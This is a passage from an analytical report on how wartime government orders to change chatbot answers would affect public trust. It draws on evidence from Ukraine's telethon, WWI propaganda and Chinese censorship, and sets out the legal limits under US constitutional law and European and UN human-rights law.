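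The Suspilne survey also separates viewers from non-viewers. Among those who knew of the broadcast, the share who watched it at least sometimes fell from 78% in July 2022 to 44% in June 2026. Over the same period, trust fell from 82% to 62% among viewers and from 25% to 9% among non-viewers. If each group had kept its 2022 level of trust, the smaller audience alone would have lowered overall trust from 70% to about 50%. The shrinking audience therefore accounts for roughly half of the fall, and lower trust within both groups accounts for the rest. This does not show that people lost trust because they stopped watching, since some presumably stopped watching because they no longer believed the programme.

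*Понад 13 мільйонів контактів щодня* (Бойко, 2026) reports that the broadcast still reached 10.5 million people in October 2026, or 42.6% of the television audience, and that its 3.1 million daily viewers were the most for any Ukrainian channel. But 28% of viewers told Suspilne's pollsters that they distrusted what they were watching, so a ministry can't judge public trust from audience figures alone.

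### Fatigue, Telegram and politics

War fatigue probably explains some of the decline. The share of Ukrainians who follow a lot of news fell from 34% in July 2022 to 21% in June 2026. Fatigue alone would lead people to stop watching, but it does not explain why the share who did not trust the broadcast at all rose from 5% to 30% over the same period.

A general loss of faith in the media is a stronger rival explanation. KIIS found that trust in Ukrainian media as a whole fell from 57% to 29% in the year to December 2023, a steeper drop than in trust in the joint broadcast. However, the broadcast was then a large part of Ukrainian media and may have pulled the overall figure down. Trust in Suspilne's own news also held up better, at about 85% of its users in both July 2022 and June 2026. The low point, 77%, came in May 2024, the month Suspilne left the joint broadcast. The timing fits the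 idea that taking part damaged its reputation, although the survey's sponsor was again the organization being rated.

The timing suggests that Telegram, the messaging app whose channels are now Ukraine's main news source, was not the chief cause of the fall in trust in the broadcast. Dutsyk and Umland cite a December 2022 survey in which 36% of Ukrainians had used its channels for political news before the invasion and 63% did so afterwards. Most of that growth therefore came while about 70% still trusted the broadcast. Between July 2022 and November 2025, the share getting news from messaging apps rose only from 63% to 65%, while trust in the broadcast fell by 32 points. Telegram may still have reduced trust slowly by giving people something to compare the official version with.

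Wartime information control may also have led people to use Telegram. *Journalists, Social Media and News Consumption* (Orlova, Slavtcheva-Petkova and colleagues, 2025) includes an August 2024 survey of 2,014 Ukrainians, in which 47% trusted Telegram channels and 20% distrusted them. People who opposed wartime restrictions on social media had 22% higher odds of trusting the channels. This is a correlation, and independent-mindedness could explain both attitudes.

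Political slant is the explanation most directly related to state control. The media monitor Detector Media put the balance on the telethon in February 2026 at 96% pro-government to 4% opposition, according to *Telethon "United News"* (2026). Representatives of the opposition party Batkivshchyna had disappeared from the telethon after a criminal case began against their leader, Yulia Tymoshenko. In a non-random 2023 survey of 132 media professionals, 62% saw the telethon as an instrument of state censorship.

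Trust in the broadcast also varies with viewers' politics. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainians no longer trust telethons* (2024) reports that in February 2024, 72% of those who distrusted Zelensky also distrusted the broadcast, while only 48% of those who trusted him trusted it. In the summer of 2026, 55% of Ukrainians still trusted the president, according to Dengi.ua's *Trust in Zelenskyy Has Declined, but Ukrainians Do Not Support Elections* (2026). Many people evidently support the wartime government but doubt its television.

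No one can say precisely how much each of these causes contributed to the fall in trust, and the starting figure may be too high. The Polish research centre OSW warns that people in wartime want to project solidarity, which can hide disagreement. Still, about 70% of the public trusted the broadcast through the end of 2022, although the state's role in it was no secret. Open state control did not reduce trust while people accepted the reason for it.

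Interviews with Ukrainian journalists, also in the collection by Orlova and colleagues, suggest the limits of that acceptance. The journalists readily withheld strike locations and troop movements, but were much more divided over whether to withhold reports of corruption in the defence ministry and abuses by recruitment offices.

### The atrocity stories of 1914–1918

The best-known historical claim about lost trust is that false stories from the First World War made people doubt true ones in the Second. The German army killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in 1914, as the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer established in *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001). The Bryce Report, an official British report of 1915, mixed accounts of such killings with lurid stories from unnamed, unsworn witnesses. In 1917 British newspapers reported that the Germans were boiling down their own dead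 for fat. The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, accepted Germany's denial of that story in 1925, and the politician Arthur Ponsonby included it in *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928), a popular book on wartime lies.

In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, advised against publicly endorsing reports of gas chambers in Poland. He said they reminded him of the corpse-fat story, "a grotesque lie" that had led people to brush aside true accounts of German crimes. The declaration that Britain and the United States issued days later did not mention gas chambers.

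The evidence about the general public is thinner. In a January 1943 Gallup poll about reports that two million Jews had been killed, 47% of Americans thought the reports were true and 29% thought they were a rumour. These figures don't show why people doubted the reports. Walter Laqueur, in *The Terrible Secret* (1980), and Deborah Lipstadt, in *Beyond Belief* (1986), treat the memory of the earlier propaganda as one cause among several. The scale of the killing had no precedent, and reporters could not visit the camps. Prejudice also played a part. In 1941 Britain's Ministry of Information advised its staff to use horror stories sparingly and not to base them on the treatment of Jews.

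Historians have good evidence that the old stories influenced some officials and editors, but much less evidence that they explain why ordinary readers doubted the news. The Committee on Public Information had left a similar suspicion of official messages in the United States.

### Sudden blocking and unused access

Two studies of China test more directly how people respond to censorship, though they measure behaviour more than trust. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts compared millions of actions by Chinese social media users before and after China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Within two days of the block, one virtual private network (VPN) app, which lets users get around such blocks, rose from below 1,000th place among iPhone downloads in China into the top ten.

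A VPN opens every blocked site, so people who got one to recover their photographs could also reach other blocked material. The new VPN users joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked Wikipedia pages on politics and followed Chinese activists, although they had shown little interest in politics before. The protests might have prompted some of that interest anyway, but the sudden jump in VPN downloads is hard to explain without the block.

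Yuyu Chen and David Yang ran a field experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing for *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They gave randomly chosen students a free tool for reaching the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of these students never activated it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also temporarily rewarded some of the students for finding quiz answers in the foreign press. These students kept reading foreign news after the quizzes ended. They learned more about events that China censors, became more critical of the government and trusted it less. They passed a little of what they learned to their roommates.

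The Instagram users had lost something they used every day, whereas most of the students had never read the sites they could suddenly open. This contrast suggests that a wartime rule would provoke the most evasion if a chatbot suddenly refused questions it had answered the week before. A rule imposed before people got used to asking such questions might provoke very little evasion. A user who moved to a foreign service to ask about missile strikes would also get its answers on every other restricted subject.

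### Surveys about chatbots

People already have doubts about chatbots in peacetime. Felix Simon and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in six countries for the *Generative AI and News Report 2025* and found that 29% trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Google's Gemini. Their question covered the services in general, and people may trust a chatbot for everyday tasks but not for news about a war. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that about half of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is wrong, and a third find it hard to tell what is true.

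Attitudes to government control are contradictory. FIRE's *People want AI regulation* describes a free-speech think tank's survey of 33 countries, in which the most common view everywhere except Taiwan was that governments and companies should regulate AI together. Yet in FIRE's own poll of May 2025, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. Both organisations campaign for free speech, and neither poll measured how people react after learning that a state has changed a particular AI answer. Calvet-Bademunt thinks many American voters may not know that governments shape chatbot answers.

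The closest experimental evidence concerns foreign state media. Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, tested labels telling viewers that the Russian government funds a video's maker. The labels reduced the video's influence, but only if viewers noticed them. People may react differently to their own government in a war they support. A direct test would give all users the same chatbot answer, with a notice for a randomly chosen group that a government order had shaped it, then show everyone an accurate evacuation warning and compare how many people in each group believed it.

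### Why hidden control can seem free

People can lose trust only over control that they notice, and some forms of control are far easier to notice than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the government controls a chatbot's answers about the war. Suppose also that an ordinary chatbot refuses a question about military losses 2% of the time, while one under a censorship order refuses 90% of the time. A single refusal should raise the user's suspicion from 10% to about 83%.

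Suppose a user thinks there is about a 10% chance that the government controls a chatbot's answers. A controlled chatbot would always give the ministry's figure as its own answer, while an ordinary chatbot would give the same figure 60% of the time, because most news reports repeat it. Hearing the figure should then raise the user's suspicion only to about 16%. A government that wants to keep the public's trust in the short term therefore has a reason to make chatbots present its figure as their own answer rather than refuse to answer.

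A secret wartime order to change a chatbot's answers damages public trust when a former employee leaks it or an independent count of graves contradicts the chatbot's death toll. Users cannot tell which earlier answers the order changed, so they may reasonably doubt every answer about the war, including the accurate ones. Other companies could lose trust as well, because users cannot easily check whether a rival chatbot follows the same order.

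Some of the public's loss of trust is deserved. If a ministry has understated its dead, people should discount its next casualty figure. They have much less reason to disbelieve its air-raid warnings, since it gains little by sending people to shelters for nothing. The danger is that the same ministry issues both, and people who have caught it in one lie may not consider whether it has a motive to lie in each case. Cavendish-Bentinck made this mistake when he doubted wartime reports of gas chambers in Poland.

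Ukraine's experience suggests that having separate channels limits the damage when people lose trust in one of them. In the December 2022 survey, 39% of respondents valued Telegram channels for timely information on missile and drone launches, so people who gave up on the joint broadcast could still get warnings. Telegram also carries false reports, which makes it a risky substitute.

Lost trust would also affect some warnings more than others. Spending an hour in a shelter is a small disruption, so it makes sense to go even if only one alert in ten is real. Leaving home for weeks can cost people their income and expose them to danger on the road, so they need to be much surer that the order is right. If a chatbot has passed off the ministry's casualty figures as its own, the family near the port may still go down to the cellar when the chatbot reports an alert, but stay in the city when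 it tells them to evacuate.

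## Limits in United States law

A company that received demand A or demand B could ask a court to block it under the First Amendment. American judges have almost never let the government stop a publication in advance, even during a war, and they are nearly as strict when the government tries to make private people repeat an official message. They have been much more willing to trust the government on other national security questions. They also have not settled whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers.

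### Prior restraint and the troopship exception

A prior restraint is an official order that forbids a publication before it appears. English governments once controlled printers this way, and one purpose of the First Amendment was to prevent it, according to Open Casebook's *Prior Restraints*. Unlike punishment after publication, a prior restraint keeps the public from seeing the text and judging whether the ban was reasonable.

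The leading case on prior restraint, Near v. Minnesota (1931), concerned the Saturday Press, a small Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. A judge closed it under a Minnesota law that let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the rule against prior restraint had a few exceptions, and that a government at war could stop a newspaper from publishing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops".

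An enemy submarine could act on a troopship's sailing date within hours, and punishing the editor later would not undo the loss. The Saturday Press had no military secrets, so the Court in *Near v. Minnesota* did not need to decide whether the government could block publication of a sailing date, but later judges have treated the troopship example as the model for any wartime exception to the rule against prior restraint.

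The Court applied the rule during the Vietnam War. In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the war, and the government got a court order that stopped publication for fifteen days. The Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. Each of the nine justices wrote a separate opinion, so the exact test is uncertain. Justice William Brennan objected that the government had claimed only that publication "could" or "might" do harm. He wrote that judges could not restrain the press on "surmise or conjecture", and he wanted proof of an immediate danger like that to a ship already at sea. Justice Potter Stewart required the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how AI regulation might fare in court, uses Stewart's wording as the test.

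The government won once, in 1979, when The Progressive magazine planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on unclassified documents and interviews, but the government argued that combining the information created the danger. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a country get one sooner. He forbade publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could do far more harm than wrongly stopping it. Congress had also authorised such court orders in the Atomic Energy Act, whereas no statute had supported the government in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The government dropped the case against The Progressive six months later, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed Warren's decision.

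Mark and Scher distinguish bans on particular material from systems in which an agency must approve a product before its release. They expect courts to permit an approval system for AI models if it has fair procedures. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly and to go to court itself to keep a film banned. A wartime government might therefore find it easier to test chatbots for military risks before release than to forbid particular answers. It would lose that advantage if the agency also tested for criticism of the war.

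### Deference in war and national security

The government has had more success in court when it punished people after they spoke. In Schenck v. United States (1919), the Court unanimously upheld the conviction of a Socialist Party official for mailing leaflets against conscription to drafted men. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that in war people would not tolerate "many things that might be said in time of peace". Hughes quoted that passage when he described the troopship exception. Schenck has little force today. Since Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the government has had to show that a speaker who urged lawbreaking intended it to happen at once and was likely to cause it.

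Korematsu v. United States (1944) is the best-known warning about judges who accept a military claim they cannot check, though it did not concern speech. The Court voted six to three to uphold the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had stayed in an area from which the army had excluded everyone of Japanese ancestry. A federal judge threw out his conviction in 1983, after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld reports contradicting the army's case. In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Korematsu was "gravely wrong the day it was decided". A judge reviewing demand A would also have trouble checking the military's claim, since few people outside the military would know whether the enemy was using chatbots to correct its aim.

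More recent cases suggest that courts still defer to the government even when they say they are protecting speech. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), American activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to take complaints to the United Nations. Six justices held that Congress could make this a crime. They accepted the government's view that peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence, but noted that the law still let people speak independently in the group's favour.

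In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted that China might use the app to collect data on the app's 170 million American users, even if it had not yet done so. They did not decide whether the fear of Chinese propaganda alone would have justified the law.

Both cases involved a foreign organisation that the government considered hostile. An American company answering its own users has no such connection, so it could argue that neither case applies. That argument would be weaker if the company ran a Chinese open-weight model.

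Two 2026 rulings on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show that judges still differ widely. The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to manage military purchases during a war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also accepted that it owed the government deference on national security, but found that the government had no "articulable basis" for fearing sabotage. Judge Lin wrote that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Neither court had to review an order to change what the public reads. Such an order would raise the free-speech issue much more directly.

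### Compelled speech

The strongest precedent against demand B is West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette, which the Supreme Court decided in June 1943, in the middle of the Second World War. The state's school board had ordered pupils to salute the flag and expelled Jehovah's Witnesses who refused on religious grounds. The Court had upheld a similar rule in 1940 by eight votes to one, but in Barnette it reversed itself by six to three. The board had defended the salute as a way to build national unity. Justice Robert Jackson, who later wrote the influential opinion in the steel seizure case, answered that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics".

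The Court later protected publishers as well as individuals. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Broadcasters have less protection because frequencies are scarce. In 1969 the Court upheld a rule requiring them to cover both sides of public issues, but it has refused to extend the scarcity reasoning to newspapers or the internet. A chatbot company would therefore argue that the law should treat it like a newspaper.

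Courts are more lenient when the state requires a business to give customers facts about what it sells. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised no fee unless the client won to disclose that losing clients might still owe costs. The state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. In National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra (2018), the Court declined to apply this test to a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded abortions. It reasoned that the notices did not describe the centres' own services and that abortion is a controversial subject.

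A 2026 case is testing the lenient Zauderer rule on AI companies. California requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. In March Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend it, holding that it was probably constitutional, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). An article in Lawfare adds that he examined the law more closely than courts usually do with disclosure rules, and thought xAI might still win. The company has appealed. According to the Institute for Law & AI, xAI wants courts to confine Zauderer to misleading advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. If it succeeds, states would also find it harder to require companies to disclose that a wartime order has shaped a chatbot's answers.

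### Whose speech a chatbot's answer is

These protections apply only when the government interferes with speech. The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech did not decide the question. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected those conversations. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled the case in January 2026.

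Lawyers have proposed three answers, and the choice between them affects the two demands differently. The effects in this table are inferences.

| Whose speech is it? | Protection against an order to withhold answers | Protection against an order to insert a message |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | Strong | Strong |
| Nobody's, but users have a right to receive it | Strong | Weaker, since users still receive everything else |
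| Nobody's, and users have no such right | Little | Little |

The argument that a model's output is the company's speech rests on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on social media. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere with those choices to get a mix of views it prefers. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data and shape a model's guardrails.

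The comparison works best for answers that a company deliberately shaped, such as through a policy of giving both sides' casualty figures, and is weaker for answers that nobody at the company foresaw. In Moody, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a person makes a protected choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling. If other judges extended that distinction to chatbots, a company might have a right to refuse a question but less of a right to answer it.

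The argument from users' rights avoids the question of whether a machine can speak. Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* relies on Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965). The Post Office had been holding back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court struck down the scheme because of the rights of the Americans who received the mail, regardless of any rights the foreign governments that sent it might have had. A chatbot user who gets a state-ordered refusal is in a similar position. She is also better placed than the users in Murthy who wanted to read other people's posts, because she asked for a particular answer.

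Some plaintiffs want courts to treat a chatbot as a product that can be defective. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one of them, a widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University. She argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

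These families have strong reasons to want compensation, but a broad ruling in their favour could help a wartime censor. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned in the Garcia case that, without protection for AI output, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what chatbots tell users. Dobson Santiago proposes a narrower rule, under which courts could hold a company liable for how it built a chatbot but not for the ideas in its answers. He admits that the two are hard to separate, since a chatbot designed to manipulate a lonely teenager does so with words. A government could exploit the same difficulty by presenting demand A as a safety feature that every chatbot must include. Judges would then have to decide whether the rule was actually aimed at what users learn.

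Courts will probably protect some AI outputs but not others. At a September 2026 discussion organised by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which often supports regulating technology companies, rejected the positions that all outputs are protected and that none are. She also said that the danger closest to the core of the First Amendment was a government's wish to control the information and viewpoints people encounter. Answers about a war are therefore among the outputs most likely to be protected. Even a court that did not protect the model's own words would have trouble upholding an order that stopped a chatbot from showing users a newspaper article, because the article is undoubtedly speech.

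### The exemption for informational materials

Congress has written one free-speech limit into an emergency power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings with foreign countries, companies and people. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using the Act to restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information. In 1994 it widened the exemption to cover any medium, with examples including films, photographs, compact disks and "news wire feeds".

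In 2020, President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict TikTok. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the Act exempts informational materials, which included users' videos. Congress passed a separate law against the app in 2024, so the Supreme Court did not have to consider the exemption when it reviewed that law.

In the hypothetical war, the exemption would stop a president from using the Act to keep an American chatbot company from buying the foreign agency's news feed, with its count of 3,100 dead. It is less clear whether the exemption would also protect the chatbot's answers to users abroad, and no court has ruled on the point. Treasury Department rules exempt only material that is "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer after the user asks. The company could argue that Congress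 exempted information in any form and that the Treasury cannot narrow the law.

The 2018 export-control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June 2026, repeats the exemption but lets the commerce secretary override it on some national security grounds. EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged limits on exporting encryption software in the 1990s, argues that controls on AI models also threaten free expression. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. If they are right, EFF's argument is weakest for the weights, which are the files that an export rule restricts.

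### Demand A in court

The government's best argument is that demand A resembles the troopship case. Reports of impacts help an enemy aim its attacks, as sailing dates do, and a chatbot can combine public facts much as Morland did in his article on the hydrogen bomb. This argument would be strongest if Congress had authorised the order and the order covered only precise, recent locations that nobody had published.

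Demand A as written goes much further, since it also covers old strikes and the ministry's own announcements. The company could ask why newspapers can still print what its chatbot must withhold. Judges often treat such a gap as a sign that a rule is unnecessary. The company could propose a short delay on exact coordinates as a less drastic alternative.

Some material would fall outside the First Amendment anyway. Tone explains that courts distinguish general information from help with a crime that the speaker knows about. If a user told the chatbot that he was directing missiles and asked it to check the last impact, the company could hardly claim that the answer was protected. The Espionage Act also makes it a crime in wartime to publish the positions of American forces intending the enemy to learn them, though a company answering ordinary users would not normally have that intent.

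In a calm hearing, a court would probably block demand A in its present form, though it might uphold a narrow version for a day or two at a time. In the first week of a war, with missiles still falling, a judge might reason as Warren did and keep the broad order in force during the litigation.

### Demand B in court

The likely result for demand B depends on the form it takes, and the assessments below are inferences from the compelled-speech cases.

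| Form | Government's best argument | Company's best argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled banner with the official figure | It names its source and leaves the model's answer alone | The figure is disputed and does not describe the company's product | Uncertain, with a slight advantage to the company |
| Ministry page first in every search | It changes only the order of the results | Choosing and ranking sources is protected, as in Moody | Company probably wins |
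| Official figure in the model's own voice | A model has no beliefs, so nobody has to profess anything | The state is dictating the company's own statement | Company very probably wins if the answer counts as its speech |
| Ban on other figures | A high count could damage morale | The order suppresses lawful reporting that embarrasses the government | Company almost certainly wins |

The government could defend the banner by citing the Emergency Alert System, under which American broadcasters and cable companies must carry a president's emergency message. Presidents have used the national alert only for tests. The comparison would be persuasive for an air-raid warning but much less so for a casualty figure, which is not urgent. The lenient Zauderer test would not help the government, because it covers only uncontroversial facts, and the figure of 1,200 is controversial when a news agency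 has counted 3,100.

The company's arguments against an order to state an official figure in the model's own voice depend more on whose speech the answer is, which is unsettled. If it is the company's speech, Barnette applies almost directly. If the law protects only the user's right to receive information, the government could reply that users still get an answer. The user's best response is that an order to state one figure as fact also removes the evidence against it, so she receives less information than she otherwise would.

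A government that expected to lose in court could put the requirement in a contract instead. It may decide what a chatbot built for federal employees tells them, because the government is paying for its own message. Its power over the public version is more limited. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make American health groups adopt its opposition to prostitution as their own policy in return for funds to fight HIV. A company could cite that ruling to challenge a contract that required its public chatbot to adopt the ministry's count.

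### Secret orders and slow courts

A publisher may win in court too late for the ruling to matter. The Saturday Press was bankrupt by the time the Supreme Court ruled for it, according to *State Governments Cannot Exercise Prior Restraint*. The Pentagon Papers case took just over two weeks, extremely fast for the Supreme Court. The order against The Progressive lasted six months.

Anthropic's two lawsuits, both filed on 9 March 2026 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, show a similar range in speed. The California court suspended the measures challenged there after 17 days. The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite its case but took 200 days to decide it, and Anthropic then asked the full court to reconsider. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, Morse notes, but a reversal now would come long after customers had found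 other suppliers. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June lasted 19 days, so even a lawsuit as quick as the one in California would barely have shortened it.

If the order comes from a judge, the company usually has to obey it while challenging it. In Walker v. City of Birmingham (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil-rights marchers who had ignored a court order, without letting them argue that the order was unconstitutional. Someone charged with breaking a statute can normally argue at trial that the statute is unconstitutional, but an executive would have to risk prosecution to use that defence.

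Secrecy can prevent a case from starting. The FBI can already demand customer records from communications companies with national security letters, which often forbid the company to mention them. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish how many national security requests it had received, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023. These laws concern customer records and do not let officials change a chatbot's answers. But Congress could attach similar secrecy to a wartime order, and the Twitter case suggests that courts might accept it.

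Users would have almost no way to challenge a secret order controlling what an AI model says. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Court dismissed a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. A user who suspected that the government had caused a model to refuse a request would face the same problem.

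The delay harms users differently under the two demands. The woman with parents near the port needs to know today about last night's strike, so a ruling 17 days later would be useless to her. The casualty figure stays relevant longer, but a court order to the company would not correct the copies that users had already made.

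## Limits in European and international law

In most of Europe, a company that received demand A or B could challenge it under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention binds 46 countries, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against them. A United Nations treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds more than 170 countries. Both treaties allow more restrictions on speech than American constitutional law does, and both let a government at war suspend some of their protections. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, and American courts do not apply it directly, so the Covenant would be of little help to a company in either country.

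### The three-part test

Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, and Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to receive and impart it. A government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions:

- Set by law: a published rule must be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids. A telephone call like demand D would fail here.
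- Legitimate aim: the purpose must be on a closed list, which includes national security and public order but not saving a government from embarrassment.
- Necessary and proportionate: the restriction must meet a real need, and a government may not impose a broad ban where a narrower one would work.

Most disputes are about the third condition. Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom (1991) concerned court orders that stopped two newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir. The Strasbourg court accepted the orders up to July 1987, when the book came out in the United States. It held that keeping them in force after that violated Article 10, because the material was no longer secret. The Convention permits prior restraints, but judges have to examine them with particular care because news soon loses its value.

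Both treaties explicitly protect the right to receive information, so the American argument about whose speech a chatbot's answer is would matter less in Europe. Users may also find it easier to sue. In Cengiz and Others v. Turkey (2015), three law academics challenged an order that had blocked YouTube across the country. The order did not target them, but the court let them bring the case because they used the site regularly, and it held that the block had no basis in law. A chatbot user who received a state-ordered refusal could make much the same complaint.

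### How derogation changes the test

A derogation is a formal, temporary suspension of some treaty obligations. Article 4 of the Covenant and Article 15 of the Convention allow one only in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government must notify the UN under the Covenant or the Council of Europe under the Convention. It can't suspend the ban on torture under either treaty, or freedom of thought and religion under the Covenant, but it may derogate from freedom of expression under both.

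| | Ordinary restriction | Under a derogation |
|---|---|---|
| When | At any time | War or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
| Purpose | One on the treaty's list | Dealing with that emergency |
| Limit | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly required by the situation |
| Notice to other countries | None | Compulsory |

In practice, "strictly required" gives governments more room than "necessary", although it sounds harder to satisfy. Judges compare the measure with the danger the country faces, and they leave the government wide discretion to decide what the danger calls for. They normally consider the derogation only if the measure has failed the ordinary test, since a measure that passes does not need one.

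Judges still review what a government does under a derogation. Turkey derogated from the Convention after the failed coup of July 2016 and jailed many journalists. In Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey (2018), the Strasbourg court accepted that the emergency was real but held that it did not justify detaining a journalist over his published opinions. It warned governments not to use an emergency as a pretext for limiting political debate.

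### Ukraine's derogations

Ukraine sent its first notice four days after Russia's full-scale invasion. The notice, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Note verbale* (2022), lists 23 measures that military commanders could take under martial law. One measure let them regulate publishers, broadcasters and network operators, use radio and television stations to address troops and the public, and forbid people to send information over computer networks. The notice also reported a state of emergency that included a ban on materials that "may destabilize the situation". Almost any bad news from the front could do that, so the phrase would probably have been too vague for the ordinary test.

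The first notice covered 14 articles of the Covenant and eight of the Convention. In April 2024 the Government of Ukraine's *Revised notification* reduced these to five and three, respectively. The table shows some of the changes.

| What the article protects or requires | February 2022 | From April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression (Covenant 19, Convention 10) | Derogation | Derogation remains |
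| Privacy and correspondence (Covenant 17, Convention 8) | Derogation | Derogation remains |
| Peaceful assembly (Covenant 21, Convention 11) | Derogation | Derogation remains |
| Thought, conscience and religion (Convention 9) | Derogation | Withdrawn |
| Equal treatment (Covenant 26, Convention 14) | Derogation | Withdrawn |
| A ban on war propaganda (Covenant 20) | Derogation | Withdrawn |

Ukraine also withdrew its derogation from the right to an effective remedy under the Convention. But the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* shows that a January 2025 notice listed that article again. Ukraine reports each extension of martial law to the Council of Europe, so outsiders can follow what it has suspended and for how long.

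The derogation probably covers the decree that merged Ukraine's national channels into one broadcast, but does not automatically make the decree lawful. The government would still have to show that the merger was strictly required. That was easier to argue in March 2022, with Russian troops outside Kyiv, than it is now.

Moldova's notice was less precise than Ukraine's. Moldova declared a 60-day emergency in March 2026 because of damage to its energy supply. Its notice said the measures might include coordinating the mass media to inform people about the emergency, but it referred only to derogating from "certain provisions" of the Convention. A company in Moldova could not have told from that wording whether the derogation covered its right to publish.

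### The duty to prohibit war propaganda

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to prohibit "any propaganda for war" by law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, reads this as covering propaganda for aggression but not support for a country's right to defend itself. It has also said that governments cannot use an emergency to justify spreading war propaganda themselves. The United States and Britain have reservations to the article to protect free speech.

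Ukraine derogated from this duty in 2022, which seems odd for the victim of an invasion. In its notice, it mentioned the duty in connection with restrictions on letters and telephone calls, which suggests careless drafting more than a deliberate choice.

Article 20 limits governments as well as publishers. If a government that had started an illegal war ordered a chatbot to justify it, the order would breach the article. A false casualty figure would not by itself be propaganda for war, so any legal challenge to demand B would need other grounds.

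### The ban on RT and Sputnik

On 1 March 2022 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, used sanctions rather than media law to ban the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The regulation forbids operators to broadcast the outlets' content or "to enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to broadcast" it (quoted in Radel-Cormann 2022, *General Court judgment T-125/22 dismissing RT France's action for annulment*). The Council also suspended their licences and distribution contracts, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Council accused Russia of a systematic campaign to distort facts.

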